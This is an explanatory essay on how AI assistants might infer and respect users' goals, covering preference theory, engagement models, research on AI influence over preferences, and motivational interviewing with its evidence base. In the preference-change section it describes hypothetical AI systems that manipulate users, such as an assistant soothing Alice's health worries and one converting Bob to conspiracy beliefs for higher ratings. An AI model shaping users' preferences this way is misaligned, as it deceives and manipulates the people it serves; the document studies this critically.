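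The standard objection, made by the philosopher Gary Watson in 1975, is that a second-order desire is just another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person better than the desire it is about. If it needs the backing of a third-order desire, that one needs backing too, and so on without end. The late worker's wish to be someone who stops at six might come from guilt or a partner's complaints, while the wish to finish the report might come from pride in their work. Frankfurt answered that a person can commit to a desire decisively, after which further levels add nothing. But this only explains how reflection can end, not why the desire it ends on should have authority. Watson looked to a person's values, meaning their judgements of what is worth doing, rather than to higher-order desires.

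When a user says "I wish I didn't want this," an assistant should treat it as good but not conclusive evidence about the user's goals. The user's reasons for a resolution matter more than whether it is a desire about another desire.

### A model of a user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how badly behaviour can mislead even a well-meaning observer. It compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may hope someone will take the bowl away.

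In the model, a user goes through a stream of items such as posts or videos. An impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2 share control:

- While system 2 is still interested, each item gives it an average value of *v*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough and gains nothing more from the session.
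- Each item has a probability *p* of hooking system 1, and the user then moves on to the next item automatically. System 2 can end the session only when system 1 isn't hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's "moreishness".

The user's expected net benefit *S* and the expected number of items *T* are

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*).

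In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that system 2 wanted, and the second covers the overrun. If *S* would be negative, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away.

With *W* = 1, *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.8, System 2 wants five items on average and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items consumed (*T*) | Net benefit (*S*) |
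|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Engagement doubles while the benefit falls to zero, and engagement peaks just before the user leaves for good. Now suppose *p* stays at 0 and the platform raises *q* to 0.9 by offering more interesting content. The user again consumes ten items instead of five, but the benefit rises from 5 to 10. A platform that measures only session length sees the same improvement in both cases.

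More generally, the main result is that when the content that maximises engagement is not the content that serves the user best, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without inner conflict, as when a long series of instructional videos covers what one short video could have taught. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement serves the user nearly as well as maximising benefit.

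The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats what they do as what they want. An assistant that learned from a month of late-night requests could make the same mistake. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest gathering other evidence, for example by asking users how long they had wanted to stay. But they assume without proof that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences, and some economists reject the whole idea.

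### Whether there are true preferences to find

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have stable preferences, and have judged policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. When experiments showed that choices shift with context, many economists treated the shifts as mistakes and tried to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise this approach in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that it models a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and they see no psychological basis for such an agent. If they are right, removing the effects of a person's tiredness, mood and habits may not uncover any consistent set of preferences.

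Suppose the late worker chooses the all-night plan at 11 p.m. but would have chosen the shorter one at breakfast. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that such reversals are common. People plan to be patient while both options are far off, then switch as the moment approaches. The worker may have made no mistake in reasoning at either hour, and may just weigh sleep against the report differently at night than in the morning. Purifying these preferences would still require calling one of the two choices an error.

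*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a reply that keeps the idea of purified preferences without assuming an inner reasoner who already holds them. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A purified preference is then one the person would hold if their own attitudes were coherent. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone won't settle the late worker's case, because they could become consistent by giving up either night work or the resolution.

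*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) ranks options using only a person's choices, without assuming hidden preferences. Roughly, *x* counts as better than *y* for a person only if they never choose *y* when *x* is available. Under weak assumptions, this ranking has no cycles, and no other criterion that always respects choice can rank more pairs of options. It still leaves many pairs unranked. The late worker sometimes picks the all-night plan and sometimes the shorter one, so neither ranks above the other. But if they never knowingly pick a plan with missing sections over a complete one of the same length, the complete plan counts as better for them. The approach therefore gives a reason not to secretly water down the plan, but it can't determine when the user should go to bed.

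Economists can make the criterion more decisive by excluding choices made under conditions such as addiction. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that deciding which conditions to exclude requires a judgement about values that cannot be derived from the choices. For example, the shorter plan wins if the 11 p.m. choice is excluded because the person was tired, but the all-night plan wins if the breakfast choice is excluded because the deadline still felt far away.

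People endorse some aims after thinking them over, and an assistant can respect those aims without assuming that the person has a complete ranking of goals. But what a person endorses may depend on when and how someone asks, so an assistant that asks about a goal may be helping to form it. Kanwal and Tran cite a classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

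### When the assistant has changed what the person wants

Judging an assistant by whether users later endorse what it did is circular if the assistant can influence what they endorse. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may find that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice then eats badly but is content and grateful for the assistant's influence, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

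To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues extend a standard model of sequential decisions so that the assistant's actions can change how a person evaluates things. In their simplest example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. What the system should do depends on which Bob does the rating:

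- If each step counts as Bob rates it at the time, the system breaks even after two exposures and comes out ahead after three, so over any longer period it pays to convert him.
- If only Bob's final view counts, it pays to convert him even when there is just one step.
- If only his initial view counts, the system leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one.

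Relying on the initial view would also hold people to ambitions that no longer suit them. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that followed his first wish would urge him on indefinitely, much as an assistant might hold the late worker to a remark from last month.

We cannot tell from the ratings alone which influence is legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that most people would welcome. A child who hates piano lessons and is later glad of them could have the same ratings as Bob. The researchers compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Under the most cautious definition, a course of action is acceptable only if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing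 nothing, whichever view they came to hold. Like Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, this requires unanimity, and in Bob's case only doing nothing qualifies.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports experimental evidence that short discussions with a chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on which way the chatbot pushed. Shifts in both directions lasted at least two weeks and grew. We therefore can't infer that someone reached a view by good reasoning just because they still hold it weeks later.

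Later work mostly looks at how a change in preference came about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that whether a developer should respect a changed preference depends on what produced it, such as whether the person deliberated over the information they had. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with philosophical inquiry, which leaves people owning their judgements. *Who's in Charge?* used more concrete criteria to classify conversations. It did not treat an assistant as distorting someone's values if it helped them put existing values into words, or if it corrected a factual mistake and their values shifted as a result. It also excused changes of view that the user had thought through and felt to be authentic, but this last test is partly circular, because Alice's contentment feels authentic to her.

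Kanwal and Tran accept that later endorsement matters but do not let it stand alone. They add four other constraints:

- The assistant should not set a person's short-term wants against their longer-term commitments.
- It should not shift their preferences too far or too fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
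- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Alice's assistant might pass the endorsement test, but it would fail the belief test if it soothed her by playing down real risks. Someone still has to choose the baseline and the limits for the constraints. Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention works poorly when a person's path already involves harm, such as addiction. Their proposal still requires value judgements, but it shows where developers have to make them.

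### Value descriptions that users can inspect

If developers and assistants have to make such judgements, users should at least be able to see them. The 2025 full-stack alignment proposal would have assistants keep an explicit, structured description of the user's values, which the user can inspect and contest. It is called "full-stack" because it aims to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value.

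*Full-Stack Alignment* criticizes two common alternatives. A list of preferences mixes values with impulses, habits and social pressure, and does not record why the person wants each thing. Plain text can record reasons, but the assistant has to guess what a phrase such as "be healthy" means. Text that comes out of long conversations may also contain suggestions from the assistant that the user merely accepted.

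The proposal builds on *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), which defines values as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". In practice, these are what a person pays attention to when making a choice that matters to them. If a user says they want to live healthily, the assistant would ask what they care about in health, and might record energy and joy in movement instead of a blood pressure target.

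For the late worker, a bare record would read "no work at night". A fuller one might read "when planning an evening, considers whether they will have unhurried time with their partner and whether colleagues are relying on them". The fuller record shows why a deadline might justify an exception and what the user would lose through a run of late nights. It also gives the user something specific to correct, for example by replying that the point was sleep, not their partner.

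Some evidence suggests that making goals visible helps. *OnGoal* (2025) describes a chat interface that tracks a user's goals and highlights where replies address them. People using the interface noticed goals that the model had missed, while people without the display tended to check later replies only against their original request. However, these were goals for a single conversation rather than for a person's life. *Full-Stack Alignment* cites a study of values in which an LLM interviewed Americans about what mattered to them in hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion. The researchers then combined the answers into a shared map of values. About 89% of participants found the process and its result fair, but this does not show that an assistant guided by such a description of values would serve one person well over several months.

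According to the proposal itself, such models of value are still mostly theoretical, and it is an open question how to tell real help with a value-laden decision from subtle manipulation. People may agree with an assistant's description of their values because it flatters them. Inspection therefore makes the circular problem easier to notice but doesn't solve it.

### Treating an inferred goal as a question

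An assistant should therefore ask the user whether its guess is right. Molinaro and colleagues recommend presenting inferred goals as suggestions that people can revise, and recording which goals the person stated and which the system proposed. A goal inferred from behaviour should not automatically be treated the same as one the person has endorsed. Involving people in setting a goal may also make them more likely to act on it. In an experiment that Molinaro and colleagues cite, people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even though the AI-generated goals were equally relevant and better worded.

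Many users would also object to an assistant that acted on its own theory of what they want. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that 18% of survey respondents opposed AI that tries to influence users, often because they wanted it to "leave the decision to the human".

Asking about everything would be tiresome, and Molinaro and colleagues suggest that clarification matters most when plausible readings would lead to substantially different actions. A standing instruction from the user can sometimes make asking unnecessary. In the 11 p.m. example above, the assistant can supply the full plan and add, "Last month you said you wanted to stop working at night. Is tonight an exception, or has that changed?" The user can give either answer without embarrassment. "Are you sure you want to break your resolution?" assumes the strict reading, which had only a 10% chance of being right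 in that example.

If the user says tonight is an exception, the assistant can keep the goal and note that it allows for deadlines. If they have changed their mind, it can delete the goal. If they ignore the question and start on the plan, the assistant has learned very little about the goal and should not treat their silence as an answer.

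## How motivational interviewing draws out a person's own reasons

When an assistant asks whether last month's resolution still stands, the user may be torn. The late worker, for example, still wants free evenings but also has good reasons to keep working. Motivational interviewing (MI) is a method for helping people who are torn in this way. The counsellor asks questions and listens in ways that bring out the client's own reasons for changing.

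At 11 p.m. the late worker wants a schedule, not counselling, so the examples below are set a few days later, when the worker sees a counsellor about the late nights.

### The righting reflex

People who hear about a problem usually try to solve it. Rollnick, Miller and Butler (2023), in *Good Practice*, a chapter for health workers, call this the righting reflex, an almost unconscious inclination to fix things that comes from wanting the best for people. With the late worker, it might produce this conversation:

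| Late worker | Counsellor | Counsellor's move |
|---|---|---|
| "I keep working until two in the morning. I need to stop." | "You do. Going without sleep can really damage your heart." | Warns |
| "I feel fine, though, and I get my best work done at night." | "You'd work faster after a good night's sleep. Set an alarm for ten and shut the laptop." | Argues, then gives unrequested advice |
| "I've tried alarms. My boss sends changes in the evening, and I'd miss them." | "Then tell your boss you're offline after seven." | Gives more advice |
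| "You don't know my boss. This job needs late nights." | "A minute ago you told me you needed to stop." | Confronts |

The counsellor's suggestions are sensible, but the worker began by saying they needed to stop and ends by defending late nights. Rollnick and colleagues show the same pattern in a conversation between a doctor and a patient hesitant about a COVID vaccine. The patient answers each of the doctor's arguments with a new objection. An ambivalent person already knows both sides of the argument, so when a helper takes one side, the person tends to take the other.

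Rollnick and colleagues accept that solving a patient's problem for them suits many medical complaints, and that patients expect and appreciate it. It works less well when the patient's own behaviour has to change, because only the patient can change it.

### Why it matters who makes the argument

The theory behind MI is that people become more committed to what they hear themselves argue for. *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* traces this idea to two theories in social psychology. One is Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs, words and actions conflict, and try to reduce the discomfort by changing one of them. For example, a worker who has just explained why their evenings matter may feel uneasy about opening their work laptop at ten at night.

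Daryl Bem's self-perception theory makes a similar prediction without relying on discomfort. Bem proposed that people partly work out their own attitudes as an observer would, from what they say and do. The worker notices how much they have said about missing their partner and concludes that the evenings must matter a lot to them.

Under either theory, pressure should weaken the effect. Someone who says "I should stop" to satisfy a pushy counsellor can attribute the words to the pressure. The theories also imply that a counsellor can accidentally strengthen the case against change. In the conversation above, the worker heard themselves make three arguments for night work. These theories don't prove that MI works, which has to be tested in trials.

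### Change talk, sustain talk and discord

Change talk is what a person says in favour of a change, and sustain talk is what they say in favour of staying as they are. Miller and Rollnick originally treated change talk as one category. Miller recalls that the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein persuaded them that it mixed different kinds of speech, such as wishing and promising. They now distinguish seven types, known by the acronym DARN-CAT, and sustain talk comes in the same forms.

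| Type | Change talk | Sustain talk |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I want my evenings back." | "I like working when it's quiet." |
| Ability | "I could stop at nine." | "I can't get this done in the daytime." |
| Reasons | "If I stopped, I'd see more of my partner." | "If I stopped, I'd miss deadlines." |
| Need | "I have to get more sleep." | "I have to keep my boss happy." |
| Commitment | "I will close the laptop at nine tomorrow." | "I'm going to carry on as I am." |
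| Activation | "I'm ready to try it for a week." | "I'll probably leave things as they are." |
| Taking steps | "I turned off my email alerts last night." | "I've just taken on another evening project." |

In the first four types, a person prepares for change, and in the last three they move towards action. Activation falls just short of a promise. A witness who told a court "I'm willing to consider telling the truth" would not have taken an oath, but they would be closer to taking one than a witness who only wished they could tell the truth. SAMHSA's *Motivational Interviewing as a Counseling Style* (2019), guidance from the US government's agency for substance use and mental health, advises counsellors to notice change talk without worrying about its type.

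Counsellors used to describe clients who argued back as "resistant". Miller credits his colleague Theresa Moyers with pointing out that most of this resistance was sustain talk, the client's reasons for not changing, which are one side of ordinary ambivalence. The rest is discord, or trouble between the client and the counsellor. "I get my best work done at night" is sustain talk, while "You don't know my boss" is a sign of discord. A counsellor can acknowledge sustain talk and move on, but should respond to discord by changing direction or listening more carefully.

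MI counsellors ask more about change talk and spend less time on sustain talk. In a decisional balance, by contrast, the counsellor explores the pros and cons of a change equally. Miller reports that in experiments, this tended to reduce ambivalent people's commitment to change. That is a reason to favour change talk if it is clear that the person wants the change, though people dispute whether doing so is manipulative.

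### The attitude behind the method

Miller and Rollnick focused on techniques in their early workshops, and were dismayed when trainees seemed to use them to trick clients into changing. "The words were there, but the music was wrong", Miller writes. In 1995 they published an account of what they had left out, which they called the spirit of motivational interviewing. *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, the opening chapter of their textbook's fourth edition (Miller and Rollnick, 2023), describes this spirit as partnership, acceptance, compassion and empowerment.

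Partnership means treating the client as the expert on their own life. The counsellor may know a lot about sleep, but the client knows their boss, their deadlines and what they have already tried without success. Miller and Rollnick compare a good conversation to dancing rather than wrestling.

Acceptance means respecting the person and taking an interest in how they see things, without necessarily agreeing or approving. Miller and Rollnick argue that people can begin to change when they feel accepted as they are, and that feeling judged tends to keep them from changing.

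Miller and Rollnick use "compassion" to mean putting the client's welfare first, rather than sympathy, which can lead a counsellor to try to fix the problem. They added compassion in the third edition of *Motivational Interviewing* because people can use some MI techniques for selfish ends, and they mention the MI book *Instant Influence* with dismay. A salesperson could skilfully draw out a customer's reasons for buying a car and still not be practising MI.

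Empowerment starts from the view that people already have much of the motivation and ability they need. Miller and Rollnick write that finding what is missing and supplying it makes sense when repairing a car or treating an infection, but usually works badly when someone is changing how they live. Empowerment also means supporting the person's freedom to choose. Telling people they can't do something often makes them want to do it, and acknowledging that the choice is theirs often makes them less defensive. In some cultures, people consider their family or community before themselves, so the late worker might reasonably see the decision as one to make with their partner.

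### The four tasks

Miller and Rollnick divide the work into four tasks. In the fourth edition, Miller and Rollnick give each of them a question:

1. Engaging ("Can we walk together?") means building enough trust for an honest conversation.
2. Focusing ("Where are we going?") means agreeing on what to talk about and which change the person is considering.
3. Evoking ("Why would you go there?") means drawing out the person's own reasons for that change.
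4. Planning ("How will you get there?") means working out what they will do.

The tasks overlap, and a counsellor may have to return to an earlier one when trust weakens or the goal changes. But focusing has to come before evoking, because the same sentence can be change talk for one goal and sustain talk for another. "I have to finish this report" is sustain talk if the goal is to stop working at night, but change talk if the goal is to become more reliable at work. A counsellor who picks the goal without the worker therefore also decides which of the worker's reasons to encourage.

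Evoking should also come before planning. The University at Buffalo's handout *MI Four Tasks* (2024) tells practitioners to resist working on how to reach a goal before they understand why the person wants it. The counsellor in the first conversation broke this rule by suggesting an alarm in the second exchange.

SAMHSA lists signs that someone is ready to plan, such as expressing more change talk and less sustain talk, asking how other people manage the change, imagining life afterwards or trying small steps. The counsellor can then ask a key question such as "What do you think you'll do?" If the answer is "It would be too hard right now", the counsellor goes back to evoking the person's own reasons for change. In their early research, Miller and Rollnick were surprised to find that people who had resolved their reluctance often changed on their own, without help making a plan.

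### The main techniques

MI counsellors use four basic skills in all the tasks: open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries (OARS). An open question, such as "What would you do with a free evening?", invites more than a yes or no. Counsellors often choose questions that a person would naturally answer with change talk. "What worries you about stopping?" is also open, but it invites sustain talk.

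An affirmation names a particular strength or effort: "You kept your evenings free for two weeks in March, even with a deadline coming." SAMHSA distinguishes this from praise and recommends starting with "you". "I'm proud of you" draws attention to the counsellor's approval rather than to what the person did.

A reflection restates something the person has said. If the worker says "I was up until two again", a simple reflection is "You had another late night." A complex reflection adds a guess at the meaning or feeling, such as "You're worn out by this." The guess can be wrong, but Lundahl and Burke (2025) say in *Understanding and Applying Motivational Interviewing for Psychological Problems* that, in their experience, a sincere guess that is close but wrong does no harm, because clients gently correct it. They warn against far-fetched guesses, such as tracing someone's stress over court-ordered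 classes to being picked last for kickball at school.

Double-sided reflections state both sides of a person's ambivalence, such as "You get a lot done at night, and you miss your evenings with your partner." SAMHSA recommends joining the two sides with "and" and putting the change talk second. Lundahl and Burke also prefer this order because people may pick up on whatever they heard last, but they present it as clinical wisdom and encourage counsellors to try it with their own clients.

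A summary gathers several things the client has said: "You miss your partner, you've managed to stop before, and your boss's evening emails are the main obstacle. Have I left anything out?" SAMHSA points out that the client then hears their own change talk for the third time, after saying it and hearing the counsellor reflect it. The counsellor chooses what goes into the summary, so the closing question gives the client a chance to correct any slant.

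To use the importance ruler, a counsellor asks a question such as "From 0 to 10, how important is it to you to stop working at night?" If the person says six, the counsellor asks "Why six and not three?", and the natural answer is a list of reasons to stop. Asking "Why not nine?" would bring out reasons to carry on. If the person says zero, there is no lower number to ask about, but the counsellor can ask what would have to happen for the rating to rise to one or two.

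The confidence ruler works the same way for the question "How confident are you that you could stop if you decided to?" Using both helps a counsellor distinguish a worker who doubts that stopping is worthwhile from one who badly wants to stop but thinks it's impossible. The second worker needs help with the obstacles more than another discussion of reasons.

Before giving advice, an MI counsellor asks permission: "Could I mention something that has helped other people?" The person can say no. Lundahl and Burke report that child welfare workers trained by one of them consistently rated asking permission as the most helpful skill they learned. Counsellors also remind people that the decision is theirs, although tone can spoil the reminder. In Lundahl and Burke's bad example, a counsellor tells a client that it is their call "whether you want to mess up your life even more".

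Ask-offer-ask is a sequence for giving information or advice. Earlier editions called it elicit-provide-elicit. With the late worker, it might go like this:

1. Ask: "What have you already tried for the evening emails? Would you like to hear what some other people do?"
2. Offer: "Some people agree on one phone number for emergencies and mute everything else."
3. Ask: "How would that fit your job?"

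The first step keeps the counsellor from recommending something the worker has already tried, and the last shows whether the idea was useful. Lundahl and Burke suggest spending about 80% of the time on the first step and 10% on each of the others, though they say they haven't tested this. An assistant with room for only one sentence at 11 p.m. can't listen for that long, but it can still ask a question before giving advice.

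### The same conversation in the MI manner

Here the late worker starts with the same words as before. The last column labels what both people do.

| Late worker | Counsellor | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| "I keep working until two in the morning. I need to stop." | "You feel you have to stop. What bothers you most about the late nights?" | Worker: change talk (need). Counsellor: simple reflection, open question |
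| "I hardly see my partner. But I get my best work done at night." | "The quiet helps you work, and you're missing time together that you care about." | Worker: change talk, then sustain talk (reasons). Counsellor: double-sided reflection |
| "I am. In March I managed to stop at nine for two weeks." | "Keeping that up for two weeks took determination. From 0 to 10, how important is it to you to stop now?" | Worker: change talk (ability). Counsellor: affirmation, importance ruler |
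| "About a six." | "Why a six and not a three?" | Worker: rates importance. Counsellor: asks "why not lower?" |
| "I want us to have dinner together again. I could tell my boss I'm offline after seven, if there was a way to reach me in an emergency." | "You want those dinners back, and you'd need to be reachable in an emergency. Would you like to hear what some other people do about that?" | Worker: change talk (desire, ability). Counsellor: simple reflection, asks permission |
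| "Sure." | "Some people keep one phone number for emergencies and mute everything else. You know your job best. How would that fit?" | Worker: gives permission. Counsellor: offers information, emphasises autonomy, asks again |

The worker now suggests being offline after seven, which they rejected when the counsellor proposed it in the first conversation. If the worker then says "I'll talk to my boss tomorrow", that is commitment, and the counsellor can help with a plan. If the worker says the phone number would never work, the counsellor should accept that and ask what might work better. Both conversations are imaginary, so they illustrate the method but are not evidence for it.

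### Scoring a counsellor's skill

A counsellor can know all these techniques and still use them badly, so researchers and trainers score recordings. A common tool is the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code, or MITI, which Moyers, Manuel and Ernst (2014), in *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1*, set out in detail. A coder learns which change the session was meant to address, then listens to a random 20-minute segment. The coder rates the segment from 1 to 5 on four global scales, starting from 3 and moving up or down:

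- Cultivating change talk: how actively the counsellor encourages the client's own language in favour of the change.
- Softening sustain talk: how far the counsellor avoids dwelling on reasons against it.
- Partnership: how far the counsellor shares power and treats the client as having expertise.
- Empathy: how hard the counsellor tries to understand the client's perspective, and how well they succeed. Warmth and sympathy alone don't count.

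The coder also counts ten kinds of behaviour. Three are signs of good MI: affirming, seeking collaboration and emphasising autonomy. Persuading and confronting are signs of poor MI. The other five are questions, simple reflections, complex reflections, giving information and persuading with permission. Advice counts as persuading with permission if the client asked for it, the counsellor asked permission first, or the counsellor made clear that the client could ignore it.

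Coders apply strict rules to affirmations. They give no credit for "Way to go!" because it isn't specific, and when a counsellor keeps repeating an affirmation, they usually stop counting it after the second or third time. An assistant that praised every message would therefore get little credit for it.

From the ratings and counts, the coder calculates four summary measures, each with a suggested threshold for fair and good practice.

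| Measure | Calculation | Fair | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational score | Average of partnership and empathy | 3.5 | 4 |
| Technical score | Average of cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk | 3 | 4 |
| Complex reflections | Share of all reflections | 40% | 50% |
| Reflection-to-question ratio | Reflections divided by questions | 1:1 | 2:1 |

Moyers and colleagues caution that these thresholds rest on expert opinion, although they think there is enough evidence to keep the two reflection thresholds. They set none for the signs of good and poor MI because they lacked data to support any.

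The second conversation is much too short to score properly, but it shows how the counting works. The counsellor makes three reflections, one of them complex, and asks three questions. The request for permission and the closing "How would that fit?" count as seeking collaboration, not as questions. The ratio of reflections to questions is therefore 1:1, which is fair, but only 33% of the reflections are complex, which is below the fair threshold. In the first conversation, the counsellor makes no reflections, persuades three times and confronts once. Language models tend to ask far more than they reflect. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) measured 0.28 reflections per question for GPT-4o with basic MI instructions, compared with 1.28 in good human sessions.

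The coding rules can also help judge an assistant's reminder at 11 p.m. "Last month you said you wanted to stop working at night. Is tonight an exception, or has that changed?" would count as a question. It wouldn't also count as a reflection, because the first sentence only sets up the second. "You said you wanted to stop, but you're working anyway?" closely resembles one of the manual's examples of confronting: "You were taking Antabuse but you drank anyway?" (Antabuse is a drug that makes people ill if they drink alcohol.) Both reminders contain the same facts, but the second sounds like an accusation.

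*Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity (MITI) code 4.2*, a page from CASAA, the University of New Mexico's addiction research centre, explains that the code is too brief to measure the client's change talk, though longer coding systems do measure it. A high MITI score shows that the counsellor was skilful, but not that the client moved towards change.

The MITI is also designed for sessions in which the counsellor favours a particular change. Moyers and colleagues say it has limited value when the client's goal is to make a decision, or when the counsellor does not want to influence which way the client goes. A counsellor who rightly stays neutral may get low marks for cultivating change talk and softening sustain talk. An assistant is in this position when it doesn't know whether the late worker would be better off with a finished report or a night's sleep. The partnership and empathy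 scales and most of the behaviour counts still apply, but a low technical score would not show that the assistant had done anything wrong.

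## What the evidence says about motivational interviewing

Before building these techniques into an assistant, a developer would want to know whether MI changes what people do and, if so, whether it works by drawing out their own reasons. Clients might instead drink less after a session because a sympathetic person listened to them for an hour, in which case an assistant that asked well-chosen questions would not reproduce what helped them.

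### Whether MI changes behaviour

Researchers have tested motivational interviewing (MI) so often that some now summarize the existing reviews. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* covers 31 reviews on substance misuse and 11 on smoking. Cochrane, an international network that pools health trials and rates how trustworthy the results are, has also reviewed MI for both.

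Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people reduce their use of alcohol, drugs, or both?* (2023) combines 93 randomised trials with 22,776 participants. Seventy-two of the trials took place in the United States, and 30 gave people only one session. Sessions lasted from 10 minutes to about two and a half hours.

The reviewers measured effects as standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' averages by the spread of individual scores. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. With an effect of 0.2, the average person who received MI does better than about 58% of the comparison group, where 50% means no effect. The table shows effects on substance use, with the reviewers' certainty in brackets. An asterisk marks results that are statistically compatible with no difference.

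| MI compared with | Right after treatment | Short term | Medium term | Long term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.48 (low) | 0.20 (very low) | 0.12 (low) | 0.12* (very low) |
| Usual treatment | −0.14 (very low) | 0.07* (low) | 0.12 (low) | 0.06* (low) |
| Assessment and feedback | No data | 0.09* (low) | 0.24 (moderate) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Another active treatment | 0.07* (low) | 0.05* (low) | 0.08* (low) | 0.03* (low) |

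The largest effect, 0.48, comes from six trials with 471 people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 0.89. The effect had more than halved by the short-term follow-up. There was almost no difference at any point between MI and other active treatments, such as an educational programme about drugs and alcohol. Lack of data does not fully explain this, since the short-term comparison includes 2,795 people and its interval runs only from −0.03 to 0.13. The best-supported benefit is over assessment and feedback, in which people received reading material and could ask questions but had no counselling, though the long-term figure for that comparison comes from only three trials.

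MI warns counsellors against telling people what to do, yet in these trials it did little better than usual treatment, which involved sharing screening results, handing out educational material and advising people to stop. The trials did not test the advice separately, so it may have contributed nothing, but there is no sign that it ruined the treatment.

Some of the trials may not have tested real MI. Cochrane asks future researchers to check and report whether counsellors practised it properly, and judged 69 of the 93 trials to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect. Good MI may therefore work better than these averages suggest. This is limited reassurance for developers, because a language model given a few lines of MI instructions may not practise it properly either.

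The evidence on smoking is weaker. Cochrane's *Does motivational interviewing help people to quit smoking?* (2019) covers 37 trials with over 15,000 smokers, followed for at least six months. It reports risk ratios, which are the quitting rate with MI divided by the rate without it. If 100 in every 1,000 smokers quit in the comparison group, a ratio of 1.24 means 124 in every 1,000 quit with MI.

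| Comparison | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| MI against no treatment | 0.84 | 0.63 to 1.12 |
| MI added to other support, against that support alone | 1.07 | 0.85 to 1.36 |
| MI against other forms of support | 1.24 | 0.91 to 1.69 |
| More intensive MI against less intensive MI | 1.23 | 1.11 to 1.37 |

The reviewers had low certainty in all four estimates. Only the last interval excludes 1, the value for no difference, and three of the five trials behind it were at risk of bias. Without those three, the ratio is 1.00, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.54. These trials don't yet establish whether MI helps people stop smoking.

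Results also vary widely between settings. *Use of the Dynamic Systems Development Method to Inform Technology-Assisted Motivational Interviewing* (2026) reports that earlier reviews and meta-analyses of MI for substance use found small to moderate, variable effects. For people experiencing homelessness, *The effectiveness of psychosocial interventions for reducing problematic substance use* (2025) pooled three studies and found an average reduction of 0.27 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that just reaches zero. Its prediction interval, which estimates where the effect would fall in a new study of the same kind, runs from a reduction of 2.07 to an increase of 1.53. With so wide a range, the average is of little help in deciding whether to use MI in a new setting, especially in chats with an AI assistant.

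For drinking and drug use, motivational interviewing probably works somewhat better than no treatment for a while, and about as well as the alternatives. A counsellor might still reasonably prefer it for the way counsellors treat people when using it.

### From what the counsellor does to what the client says

According to MI's theory, the counsellor's technique changes what the client says, and what the client says changes what they later do. The substance-use trials offer little evidence that motivation rises in between. Compared with no intervention, MI had no detectable effect on readiness to change (effect size 0.05, from five trials with 1,495 people), although the certainty of the evidence was very low.

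The best-known evidence against confrontation comes from *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (Miller, Benefield and Tonigan, 1993). The researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up and randomly assigned them to directive, confrontational counselling, client-centred counselling or a waiting list. Participants cut their drinking by 57% within six weeks and kept the reduction up for a year. Clients resisted the confrontational style more. The more the therapist confronted a client, the more that client was drinking a year later, with a correlation of 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

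*Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* found no difference between the two styles in their overall effect on drinking, so its randomised comparison does not show that confrontation makes drinkers worse. People often cite the correlation between confrontation and drinking as proof, but the trial randomised only the style each client received, not how often the therapist confronted them. Clients determined to go on drinking may argue more and so provoke more confrontation. With roughly 14 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a real difference between the styles. The finding about resistance is better supported, because the randomly assigned groups did differ in how much clients resisted.

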